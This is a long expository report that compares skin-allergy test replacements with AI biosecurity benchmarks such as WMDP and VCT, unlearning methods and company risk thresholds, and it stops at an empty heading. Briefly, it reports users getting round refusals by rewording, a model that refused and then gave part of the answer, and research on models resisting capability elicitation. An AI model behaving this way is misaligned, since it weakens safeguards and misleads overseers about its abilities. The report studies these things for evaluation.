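The "2 out of 3" approach can't distinguish a strong allergen from a weak one. The two approaches that use software can, because they add up points. DPRA and h-CLAT contribute up to three points each, and the software contributes up to one. A total of 6 or 7 puts the chemical in Category 1A, for strong sensitisers, 2 to 5 puts it in 1B, and anything lower puts it in neither. A chemical with two points from each laboratory test and one from the software has 5 and goes in 1B, but one more point would move it to 1A.

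These estimates are less reliable than the yes-or-no result from "2 out of 3". The first version of the points system put 41 of 60 chemicals (68%) in the same category as the human data, and it rated 7 of the 20 strong sensitisers as weaker ones. The mouse test was no better. It categorised 28 of 47 chemicals correctly (60%) and underrated 7 of 16 strong sensitisers. Neither method classified a strong sensitiser as harmless.

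To set safe limits for an ingredient, companies need a dose as well as a category. In 2025 the OECD added a statistical model called SARA-ICE to its skin sensitisation guideline. The model estimates the dose with a 1% chance of sensitising people. It draws on data for more than 400 chemicals, from laboratory tests and from people or mice (Unilever, *SARA-ICE Defined Approach added to OECD skin sensitization guideline*, 2025), so the LLNA, a mouse test, still influences some of the methods meant to replace it.

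Germany and Switzerland proposed a simpler option in 2023. Their method puts laboratory results into a published regression formula to calculate a starting dose for risk assessment, according to the OECD's *Second commenting round on the draft Updated Test Guideline 497* (2025). The OECD added the method to Guideline 497 in July 2026.

### What regulators accept in 2026

The EU has gone furthest. Under REACH, a company that needs new data must start with non-animal tests. *Skin sensitisation* (2021), advice from the EU's chemicals agency (ECHA), says the company may test on animals only if those tests don't suit the substance or don't give enough information to classify it and assess its risks. A negative result from "2 out of 3" can be enough, but after a positive one the company still has to find out whether the chemical belongs in Category 1A, for example with the points system.

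On 1 June 2026 the European Commission also published a plan for phasing out animal tests of chemicals more generally. *Commission accelerates transition away from animal testing in chemical safety assessments* (2026) describes the plan as a set of actions to speed up the development, validation and use of other methods.

American regulators accept the new approach but have not made it compulsory in the same way. The EPA began accepting non-animal methods for skin allergies in April 2018, three years before the OECD guideline, under a draft policy that took effect immediately. In June, the EPA (2026) issued a list of approved methods for industrial chemicals, which includes OECD combinations for identifying sensitisers, judging their potency and estimating a starting dose. The agency expects most methods on the list to count as one part of the evidence. Pesticide companies may still use the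 LLNA, including a version that the EPA says needs 40% fewer animals.

The OECD has made the non-animal approach easier to adopt by allowing more tests in it. Since 2025, laboratories have been able to substitute certain similar tests for the original ones in "2 out of 3" and the points system. In July 2026 the OECD also approved two more tests of the keratinocyte step (Slankster-Schmierer, 2026, *OECD Releases 2026 Test Guideline Updates*). One does not need serum from unborn calves, which laboratories often use to grow cells.

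The OECD deleted its guideline for the LD50 test, but it has kept both animal guidelines for skin allergy. Its update to the guinea pig guideline, *Skin Sensitisation Guinea Pig Maximisation Test and Buehler Test* (2021), changed only the introduction, which now directs users to newer tests. The OECD is still improving the mouse test. *Draft Test Guideline No. 429 on the local lymph node assay* (2025) proposed letting laboratories count the cells in the lymph nodes instead of injecting mice with radioactive thymidine, and justified the work on the grounds that non-animal methods can't handle some substances.

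Those substances can include metals, other inorganic compounds and mixtures. The expert group also excluded mixtures and plant extracts of uncertain composition from its reference data, so the comparison with people provides little information about many finished products, such as pesticides. For single organic chemicals that the laboratory tests can handle, the case for keeping the LLNA as the default has been weak since 2021, and in the EU it is already no longer the default for industrial chemicals. The guinea pig tests are a better example of lock-in, because some Asian and Pacific regulators still preferred them in 2018, long after the less subjective mouse test became available.

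## The WMDP benchmark in AI biosecurity

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions. Researchers use it to estimate how much an AI model knows that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, released it in March 2024 with the data company Scale AI and other partners. The AI company xAI still publishes its models' scores, which are now about 90% on the biology questions, but it is hard to find a model release decision that depends on these scores.

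Toxicologists could check the mouse test for skin allergies against results from human volunteers. Nobody has a comparable record of attacks people carried out with help from AI models, so the evidence for and against WMDP is indirect.

### Why build a public test?

In October 2023 a US executive order called for research into whether AI could help people develop weapons of mass destruction. AI companies were already designing tests for this. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) objected in *The WMDP Benchmark* that these tests were private and covered only a few routes to an attack. A model could score low on them and still be dangerous in ways nobody had tested, and outside researchers could not use them to look for remedies.

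WMDP was built partly as an automated test that anyone could run as a proxy for measuring hazardous knowledge, and partly as a test bed for unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a model that has already learned it. Companies usually train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users sometimes find wordings that get round the refusal. If the knowledge has been removed, the model can't reveal it however the request is worded.

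### Questions that are safe to publish

A public test of dangerous knowledge could spread that knowledge. Li and colleagues therefore divided knowledge into three levels. The lowest is ordinary science, which a model should keep, and the highest is instructions for weapons, which it should not have. WMDP's questions come from the middle level, which covers knowledge that comes before the dangerous kind, is closely related to it or forms part of it.

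Academics and technical consultants first described how an attacker might proceed and then wrote questions about what the attacker would need to know. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question for quality. The team dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive, and two more experts judged the sensitivity of each biology and chemistry question. Lawyers also helped check the set against US export controls. The project cost more than $200,000.

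| Subject | Questions |
|---|---|
| Biology | 1,273 |
| Cybersecurity | 1,987 |
| Chemistry | 408 |
| Total | 3,668 |

The biology questions cover six topics, including the history of biological weapons and the modified viruses used in gene therapy. The writers left out some areas because even indirect questions about them seemed too risky.

The screening made WMDP publishable but somewhat less valid, because the benchmark lacks the questions that experts considered most dangerous. Li and colleagues could measure part of this loss because they had kept 122 biology questions that they removed as too sensitive. They tested Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on these questions before and after trying to remove its hazardous knowledge. Both times, it scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones.

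That is reasonable evidence that the public questions can substitute for the private ones. But it comes from one small model, and both sets had the same format and came from the same project. It also doesn't show whether either set predicts what a person could do with the model's help.

### Is knowledge the right thing to test?

Li and colleagues drew stronger conclusions from low WMDP scores than from high ones. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine its facts into a working sequence of steps.

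This made WMDP useful for only a limited range of models from the start. When it came out, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 82.2% on the biology questions, so even then the test could not reassure anyone about the best models.

A common objection is that knowledge isn't what stops people from making biological weapons, because they also need equipment, materials and practical skill. Li and colleagues gave three replies:

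- The physical obstacles may not last, since laboratory work is becoming easier to automate or to hand over to contractors.
- Some knowledge helps people get past the physical obstacles.
- Knowledge can make an attack worse even if it makes success no likelier. If an attacker's chance of success stays at 1 in 1,000 but the attack would kill ten times as many people, the expected number of deaths is ten times higher.

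These are good reasons to test knowledge, but they don't make the score a measure of risk. A model that goes from 80% to 90% answers about 127 more questions correctly, but these reasons give no way to tell how much more dangerous that makes it.

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg's (2025) survey of eight AI developers for the research group Epoch AI, also took the objection seriously. Sceptics stress skills that people can learn only through hands-on practice, which written questions can't test. Ho and Berg thought the sceptics somewhat overstated the importance of these skills, because expert virologists did not seem to rank them far above other obstacles. They concluded that the companies' tests were not strong evidence that AI could help amateurs make biological weapons, but that nobody could rule it out.

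### A test bed for removing knowledge

WMDP has been more clearly useful for its other purpose. Li and colleagues released it with an unlearning method called RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which works on a model's activations, the numbers that each of its layers computes from a text and passes on to the next. RMU needs a set of texts on the hazardous subject, called the forget set, and a set of ordinary texts, called the retain set. Li and colleagues used the biology papers behind the WMDP questions for the first and Wikipedia articles for the second. They then adjusted three of the model's layers to make this quantity as small as possible:

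*L* = average of ‖*h*(forget) − *c***u**‖² + *α* × average of ‖*h*(retain) − *h*₀(retain)‖².

Here *h* is the activations of the adjusted model at a chosen layer, and *h*₀ is those of the original. The vector **u** is a fixed random direction, and the constants *c* and *α* set the strength of the two terms. Suppose the layer computes only two numbers, **u** is (0.6, 0.8) and *c* is 10. The first term pushes the activations for every hazardous text towards (6, 8), so later layers can no longer distinguish these texts. The second term keeps the activations for ordinary text where they were.

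RMU brought three open models close to the 25% that guessing would give, with little damage to their scores on MMLU, a general exam in 57 subjects:

| Model | WMDP biology, before | After | MMLU, before | After | MMLU virology, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% | 31.2% | 58.1% | 57.1% | 52.4% | 25.9% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% | 30.7% | 72.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 22.3% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% | 34.0% | 68.2% | 67.1% | 50.0% | 34.3% |

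As the last two columns show, RMU's main side effect was to remove most of the models' knowledge of introductory virology, which medical students and nurses have good reason to ask about. The removal was also not permanent. When Li and colleagues retrained a treated model on the cybersecurity forget set, its score recovered. They did not count this as a failure, because they had designed the method for companies that keep their models on their own servers and can apply it just before release. But it ruled RMU out as a safeguard for models that anyone can download and retrain.

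In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tackled that problem using the same benchmark. They filtered biology texts out of the training data and trained models from scratch, rather than removing knowledge afterwards. Their stricter filter discarded 8–9% of the documents. The filtered models showed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. They also resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing material, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred. Filtering is only a partial defence, because the models could still use hazardous information when someone put it in the prompt.

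This research would have been difficult without a public test. O'Brien's team used WMDP's forget set to build the filters and its questions to measure their effect. The models were small, with 6.9 billion parameters, and the team stopped training the unfiltered one once it reached about 50% on the biology questions. A test hard enough to challenge the best models would probably have been useless here, because a small model would score near chance even without filtering, leaving no drop to measure.

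### Answers without questions

O'Brien and colleagues also found the most serious fault in WMDP. They gave three models the four answer options for each biology question but left out the question. The models scored 50%, 51% and 55%, about twice the 25% expected from guessing. The one that scored 55% had a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, before WMDP came out, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers. Always picking the longest option gives a score of 46%, perhaps because a precise right answer takes more words than an invented wrong one.

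All three models chose the right option for the same 405 questions. If their successes had been unrelated, all three would have been right on only about 180, so they were evidently using many of the same cues. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the 405 questions and kept the other 868 as a more robust version of the test.

The fault changes what a score means. Suppose a model gets the 405 questions right from the wording of the options alone and guesses on the other 868. It can expect to get a quarter of those right, or 217, for a total of 622 out of 1,273, or 49%. A reader who assumed that an ignorant model scores 25% would conclude that this one knew almost a third of the answers.

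The table below applies the same arithmetic to other scores. The middle column assumes that a model knows some answers and guesses the others with a one-in-four chance of being right. The last column assumes that the model gets the 405 right without needing to know the answers, and shows how many of the other 868 it must know.

| Reported score | Share known, by the usual correction | Share of the 868 known, if the 405 come free |
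|---|---|---|
| 49% | 32% | 0% |
| 65% | 53% | 32% |
| 82% (GPT-4) | 76% | 65% |
| 90% | 87% | 80% |

The correction is small for a model that scores 90% and large for one that scores 50%, so it matters less for the leading companies' models than for research on removing knowledge, where most scores are low.

It would be wrong to treat the 405 questions as worthless, though. A model can sometimes spot the right option because it is the only true statement among the four, and that takes knowledge. O'Brien's own results suggest that this happened often:

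| Training data | All 1,273 questions | The 405 dropped | The 868 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weaker filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Stricter filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

Filtering biology out of the training data lowered accuracy on the 405 questions by 17 to 24 points, compared with about 9 points on the others. The drop on the 405 should have been small if models answered them only by tricks such as picking the longest option. The filtered models, which had seen little of the relevant biology, scored about 40%, so the 49% in the example is closer to a worst case than to the score of a typical model without the relevant knowledge.

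This also casts some doubt on RMU. It lowered Zephyr-7B's score to 31%, below both the filtered models' scores and the 46% that anyone can get by picking the longest option. A model that had only lost its knowledge of virology should still have been able to use some of the cues in the wording. RMU seems to have stopped the model from processing questions on the subject properly rather than removing its knowledge. Li and colleagues suspected something similar because they had changed only three layers, and the recovery after retraining also supports this interpretation.

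The cues may also have misled O'Brien's team. In one experiment they trained models on documents full of false biology, expecting the scores to fall, but some of the filtered models' scores rose. False documents can't teach true facts, so the team suspected that the text had made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit the wording of the options.

### Saturation

By June 2025, when Ho and Berg published their survey, WMDP was one of the three public benchmarks that AI developers most often reported for biological risk. Google, for instance, had included it in the model card (the technical document released with a model) for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ho and Berg judged it largely saturated and thought many of its questions resembled a science quiz more than the work of making a weapon. They suggested, as a charitable explanation, that its builders had designed it for unlearning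 research and not to measure practical laboratory knowledge.

They preferred the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks about experiments that have gone wrong. Like Li and colleagues, they thought that a low score on a benchmark was reassuring but a high one was ambiguous. Once a benchmark is saturated, every leading model's score is ambiguous.

Ho and Berg acknowledged that public benchmarks were the only biological tests whose results outsiders could easily compare between companies and over time. Companies described their private tests so briefly that readers often couldn't tell what a score meant. Four of the eight developers, including xAI, had released no information about testing for biological risk.

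### xAI's thresholds

xAI is the clearest example of a company that considered tying decisions to WMDP. In February 2025 it published xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)*, which proposed maximum scores on several benchmarks. Safeguards would be adequate only if the model stayed within them. The table compares three of these limits with the scores that xAI published for Grok 4.6 in August 2026:

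| Benchmark | Illustrative limit, 2025 | Comparison given in the draft | Grok 4.6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65% | GPT-4: 82.2% | 90.0% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 50% | GPT-4: 55.3% | 90.1% |
| VCT | 15% | Expert virologists: 22.1% | 67.4% |

xAI did not break a promise when Grok 4.6 exceeded these limits. It had offered the numbers only as examples, said it would choose the real ones later, and applied the draft only to models it had not yet begun to develop. It also allowed for releasing a model that exceeded a limit if the benefits outweighed the risks.

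The two sets of numbers also differ in how they treat safeguards. The draft's limits were meant to check whether safeguards worked, so they applied to a model with its safeguards on. A model that refuses to answer gets no credit, which is why xAI could propose a limit of 65% when GPT-4 had scored 82% about a year earlier. For the Grok 4.6 card, xAI turned the production safeguards off to find out what the model could do without them.

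If Grok 4.6 refused questions at random and otherwise kept its accuracy, it would have to refuse roughly 28% of WMDP's biology questions to get down to the draft's 65%, and roughly 78% of the VCT's questions to get down to the draft's 15%. xAI reports that the model, with safeguards, refused every dangerous biology request in one internal test, but it gives no WMDP or VCT score with the safeguards on.

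Experts had removed the WMDP questions they thought too sensitive to publish, and many of the remaining questions concern ordinary medical research. A company could therefore have met a limit of this kind by making its model refuse gene therapy researchers, without making it any better at refusing attackers. Testing without safeguards avoids this problem and also indicates what harm the model could enable if the safeguards failed.

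xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, omits the numbers. The company now says that it may use public and internal benchmarks, but it names none for biology and gives no numerical limits. It refers to thresholds and risk tiers without defining them. It bases the final decision on an overall judgement of the evidence, which can include attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model.

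There are good arguments for that change. Any fixed limit on WMDP would have become outdated, and a company that relies on a single score can be misled by its faults. But outsiders can no longer check the result. In the Grok 4.6 card, xAI says the model scored below the framework's safety thresholds on dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses), but the framework does not include those thresholds.

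If xAI has a separate threshold for WMDP biology without safeguards, it must be above 90%, which leaves less than ten points between the threshold and a perfect score. The threshold may instead apply to a model with safeguards on, but xAI has not published the score that would show whether Grok 4.6 met it. The remaining possibility is that WMDP has no threshold of its own and xAI weighs it with everything else.

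xAI also concludes that the scores indicate "limited actionable uplift for an already-trained actor". Uplift is the increase in what a person can achieve with an AI system compared with other resources, such as the internet. The phrase leaves out people without training, although Li and colleagues had named wider access to existing threats as one of the main dangers of AI in biology. And a high score on a knowledge test can't establish that uplift is limited, for the same reason that it can't establish that uplift is large.

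The WMDP results would be of little help in such a judgement, because WMDP biology no longer detects changes that other tests do. Grok 4.5 had scored 90.9%, and Grok 4.6 got about 11 fewer questions right, a difference that could easily be chance. On a benchmark of practical laboratory skills in the same card, the score rose from 71.1% to 80.7%, and xAI describes Grok 4.6 as its most capable model.

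xAI's use of WMDP is also weaker evidence of the benchmark's standing than it may appear. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety and the last-named author of the WMDP paper, has advised xAI on safety, and the paper lists xAI among its authors' affiliations. There is nothing improper in a company using a test that its adviser helped to build. But xAI had a closer connection to this benchmark than most companies would, which may help to explain why it wrote WMDP into its draft and has kept reporting it.

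### Do any decisions depend on it?

WMDP's builders warned from the beginning that a high score didn't mean a model was dangerous, and users have been able to read about its saturation and the clues in its answer options since 2025. Alternatives have also been available since then. xAI already runs the VCT alongside WMDP, and researchers who want a better version of the same test can use the 868 questions.

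Whether the WMDP score still guides decisions depends on who is using it, and there is no public sign that it guides decisions about releasing models. xAI's draft framework would have given it real influence, but the current framework doesn't mention it, and nothing in the Grok 4.6 card suggests that a score of 85% or 95% would have led to a different outcome. On this evidence, WMDP isn't locked in as a test for release. It looks more like BLEU in its later years, when people kept reporting the score after they had stopped relying on it. But a translation researcher who sees an old BLEU score knows roughly how to read it, while a member of the public who sees 90% on a test named after weapons of mass destruction may be alarmed for no good reason, or reassured when the company says that this is below its threshold.

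The score still matters in research. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) used WMDP and the VCT as its biosecurity tasks to study whether a model can resist training meant to bring out its abilities. Researchers who develop ways of removing knowledge from models use WMDP scores to argue that one method beats another, and these comparisons influence which methods others adopt. There is a fair case that this is mild lock-in. An author with a new method wants to compare it with RMU, whose published results cover all 1,273 biology questions, so the full set stays in use despite its faults.

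Switching to the 868-question subset would take little work. Its questions are all in the full set, so an author can calculate both scores from a single run, and anyone can download the open models that Li and colleagues used and score them again. Rescoring them would also show whether the best unlearning methods keep their order once the easiest questions to guess are removed. The order of O'Brien's two filters changed. The stricter one did better by 1.2 points on the full set and worse by 0.8 on the subset, though both gaps are small enough to be chance.

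## Harder tests and human trials in AI biosecurity

AI companies now judge biological risk mainly with harder questions, longer tasks and experts' opinions of a model's work. Anthropic did not include WMDP among the biological risk tests it described in July and September 2026. The research organisation SecureBio does not use WMDP either when it tests OpenAI's models before release. Both use the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), but it has had little visible influence on recent decisions.

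Researchers have also started to measure directly how much AI helps people. In two trials with novices, both published in 2026, AI made a large difference to solving biology problems on a computer and a small, uncertain difference to laboratory work.

### Practical problems in virology

SecureBio developed the VCT with the Center for AI Safety, which also released WMDP. The test's 322 questions include images and cover things people usually learn at the laboratory bench, such as why an experiment failed. SecureBio left out overtly hazardous material. In an invented example in the same style, a test-taker might see a photograph of a dish in which healthy cells have come loose and have to decide which of five handling mistakes could explain it.

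A model has to select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. The invented question has five statements and therefore 32 possible answers, so a random guess would be right about 3% of the time, compared with 25% on WMDP. Tricks such as picking the longest option should rarely work either.

The questions are hard for people too. Virologists who answered questions in their own areas, with access to the internet, averaged 22.1%. Recent models score more than twice that:

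| Model | Results from | VCT score | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | April 2026 | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mid-2026 | About 54% | SecureBio |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 59% | Anthropic |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 67.4% | xAI |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 58% | Anthropic |

GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken the test, although experts often answer only some of the questions. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* and is for the model without Codex, OpenAI's software for running it as an agent.

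Small differences in this table mean little, because the testers used different settings. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports new results for two older models, which Anthropic retested after updating the software it uses to run the VCT. (Anthropic and OpenAI call their model cards system cards.) Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, so the two changed places. Three points on this test is about ten questions, and Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful.

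The VCT is less saturated than WMDP, since the best published score is still only two-thirds. But its threshold is no longer useful. Anthropic calls a result notable if it reaches the experts' 22.1%, and even Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model than those in the table, scored 45%. If every new model is certain to pass a threshold, passing it doesn't help a company decide which safeguards the model needs.

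The comparison with experts is also easy to overinterpret. A virologist who gets 22% of these questions right may still be very good at the job, where they can look at the dish again, ask a colleague or repeat the experiment.

### Answers in the model's own words

Test designers can avoid giving clues in answer options by asking questions without them. In 2025 OpenAI rewrote 108 multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols so that a model had to answer in its own words. SecureBio's World-Class Bio takes the same approach with 96 questions about knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. Each answer is graded against a list of points it must include and points it must leave out. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, about nine points more than GPT-5.5.

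Anthropic also uses two long virology tasks, in which the model works through a whole process instead of answering separate questions. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable. Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. This threshold therefore no longer separates the company's leading models either.

Other tests give the model software tools. In one SecureBio test, the model has to rebuild a published AI tool for biology from the paper that describes it. GPT-5.6 Sol's versions recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average.

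Open-ended tasks are harder to grade than multiple-choice questions, and bad grading can make the results of even a realistic task useless. Anthropic has had this problem with a test of whether models can get around DNA suppliers' checks on orders. The automatic grader may reject approaches that would work and accept designs that would not. Anthropic now doubts that the results are a meaningful proxy for real success, and it plans to drop the test from future cards.

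Refusals also make scores hard to interpret. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 questions and gets 8 of the other 10 right. It scores 8% if refusals count as wrong and 80% if the tester leaves them out. The 80% figure may be too high, because the questions the model answers may be the easier ones. When SecureBio gave Claude Opus 4 a test about high-concern pathogens, the model refused more than 90% of it but did better than GPT-5.5 on the rest.

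Companies partly avoid this problem by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual safeguards. Anthropic did so for several of the Mythos 5.1 tests, though even that version occasionally refused.

Anthropic's choice of tests has changed quickly. Its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 covered knowledge questions about biological weapons, a public set of biology research questions called LAB-Bench, and a test of creative biology. By July 2026, Anthropic had dropped all three from its list of automated tests for biological risk, kept the VCT and the long virology tasks, and added two new tests of biological design.

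### Known weapons and new ones

AI companies classify their models by what someone could do with them. In May 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* reported that companies were converging on a threshold based on uplift to non-experts. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

OpenAI calls this threshold "High". A model reaches it if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In the *ChatGPT agent* system card, OpenAI applied the label as a precaution to the product, which was released in July 2025. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the product could give such help.

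A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treated all three models in the new family as High, including Luna, the cheapest. The classification therefore no longer distinguishes OpenAI's strongest model from its cheapest. OpenAI first assigned its higher level, Critical, in September 2026, to GPT-6 Astra for its cybersecurity skills.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons capabilities. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, if a well-resourced team working on new weapons could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

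Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident that any model passes CB-1, but it treats its leading models as if they do and protects them accordingly. These protections don't require proof from a biology score, so a slightly higher or lower score would not change them. The open decision is about CB-2, for which the company has relied mostly on evidence from outside its automated tests.

### What decided Anthropic's classifications

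In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

Opus 5 followed in July. Its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) reports automated test results similar to Mythos 5's, and slightly better on some tests. Anthropic still concluded that Opus 5 was the less capable of the two for this purpose, partly because of an experiment in which each model had to run a protein design project alone. The models had 24 hours and a budget of $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle-regulating protein but not to its near-identical relative.

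Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. Anthropic ran an early version of Opus 5 twice. In one run the model produced 17 unranked designs after giving up on part of the goal, and in the other it produced nothing because it kept getting stuck checking its own work.

This is a more realistic test than a set of questions for judging whether a model can replace a specialist, but the evidence is limited because Anthropic ran Mythos 5 only once and the final version of Opus 5 might have done better. The outcome mattered because Opus 5 went on sale with the same biological protections as the older Opus 4.8, while Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, had stricter ones.

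In September, Anthropic brought in more people to test Mythos 5.1. Experts worked with the model on dangerous scenarios and rated its help from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search, to 4, for insights that few experts could provide. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet given one of Anthropic's models a 4.

By contrast, in another exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the five teams included plant disease specialists. Those two teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best of the other three teams beat one specialist team on every measure.

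If generalists with an AI model can nearly match specialists, the model is doing some of what CB-2 describes. Seven of nine participants said they could not have done the task without the model, but there were only five teams and all of them used AI, so it is unclear how much of the result was due to the model.

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 was below the CB-2 threshold because of weaknesses experts had noticed, such as a lack of new ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only a knowledgeable user would catch. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 gave the same kind of reason, as that model had not improved on several of these weaknesses. Both models still received the stricter biological safeguards. Because Anthropic applies these safeguards before a model reaches the threshold, the threshold's exact position is somewhat less important.

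Anthropic has also updated its threshold for new weapons, one of the safety policy changes listed in its August *Risk Report* (2026).

### How many experts are enough?

Outside reviewers examined the Mythos 5.1 card in September. They agreed that the model was probably below CB-2 but objected that the decision depended far too much on a small number of experts, possibly fewer than ten. Only three had rated the model's help with chemistry. Two rated it 3, the level of a knowledgeable specialist, and the third rated it 0. The median is 3 and the average is 2. If one of the first two had also given a 0, the median would have been 0.

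The reviewers also wanted someone outside Anthropic to check its conclusions. The company had given outside testers access to a near-final version of the model to assess other risks, but had disclosed no outside check for biology.

Automated tests with a proper human comparison could relieve some of the pressure on experts. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics supplies one and has given it to 57 people from the job market for machine learning in biology. Participants get measurements for a set of RNA sequences, predict the results for others and then design sequences that should do better. Dyno hasn't published the sequences, so models can't have memorised the answers the way they did for some SWE-bench tasks. Opus 5's average result beat those of at least three quarters of the people.

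Even here, the reviewers thought the comparison might be unfair to the models. People had two to three hours for the task, while models had two hours and a limit of one million tokens, the units of text they process. The reviewers estimated that people had two to ten times the models' resources. If so, the test understates what the models could do.

The latest exercise involved more people. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the company's newest models on 9 November, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes the results from their system card. Participants in two scenarios had 16 hours to produce a report with the model's help. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 for the reports produced with Opus 5.5. Assuming eight-hour days, the 15-day estimate implies a speed-up of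 about 7.5 times. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again judged the model to be below CB-2.

Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have changed it. He also doubted that this way of testing would reveal a sudden jump in ability before the model was released. A company can easily address the first complaint by stating in advance which ratings would count as crossing the threshold. But with so few raters, a precise cut-off could be as sensitive to one person's opinion as the chemistry ratings were.

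### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. The current version, v3.1, is dated 17 April 2026.

Google DeepMind applied an earlier version in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) and concluded that the model had not reached the critical level for these weapons. It found that the model's information was accurate and occasionally usable, but generally not complete or detailed enough to make attackers with limited resources much more capable. This too was a judgement about the quality of the help, and a knowledge score could not have settled it. The next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was the first to outscore every expert on SecureBio's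 VCT.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) uses a different kind of threshold. A model falls in the highest risk category if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of the threats Meta lists. A company can't show this with a benchmark, because it also has to consider what the person could do with other tools.

### Testing the safeguards

Once a company assumes that a model is dangerous, it needs to know whether the safeguards work. SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark tests this with 542 prompts, some that a model should refuse and some that it should answer. The best systems refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% and correctly answered 99% of the safe ones.

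A model can refuse a request and still give the user some of what they asked for. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, the model sometimes declined a request and then gave part of the answer as a supposedly safer alternative.

Companies also keep adjusting safeguards after release, so a score from launch day can become outdated even if the model itself stays the same. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports repeated tests of models from ten developers between 6 October and 5 November. Most scores were stable, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%.

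### Two trials with novices

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people an AI model, give others only the internet, and compare the results. Meta did this for *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), giving pairs of participants six hours to write plans for fictional chemical or biological attacks, and found no significant uplift. But a written plan is also a proxy, since a plan that looks good to graders may fail in a laboratory.

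Hong and colleagues (2026) tested laboratory work itself in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt five tasks with AI models or with the internet alone. Together, the tasks represent a process used in virology. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, using problems that could be done at a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours.

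| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang, Knight and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Laboratory | Computer |
| Tasks | Five laboratory tasks | Eight sets of problems |
| Comparison group | Internet only | Internet only |
| Effect of AI | 1.42 times the success on a typical task | 4.16 times the accuracy |
| 95% interval | 0.74 to 2.62 | 2.63 to 6.87 |

Suppose 20% of people succeed at a laboratory task with only the internet. The estimate of 1.42 means that about 28% would succeed with AI, with an interval from about 15% to about 52%. The laboratory trial is therefore compatible with AI lowering the success rate, leaving it unchanged, or more than doubling it.

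The trial mainly measured how many people completed the central tasks of the process. In the AI group, 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, or about four people against five. With numbers this small, the trial could easily have missed an important effect. Even if ten people in the AI group had finished, twice as many as in the internet group, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

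The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, though that could also be chance. Hong and colleagues calculated the 1.42 figure after the trial by combining the data from all the tasks, so it is weaker evidence than a result they had planned to test.

### Why the results differ

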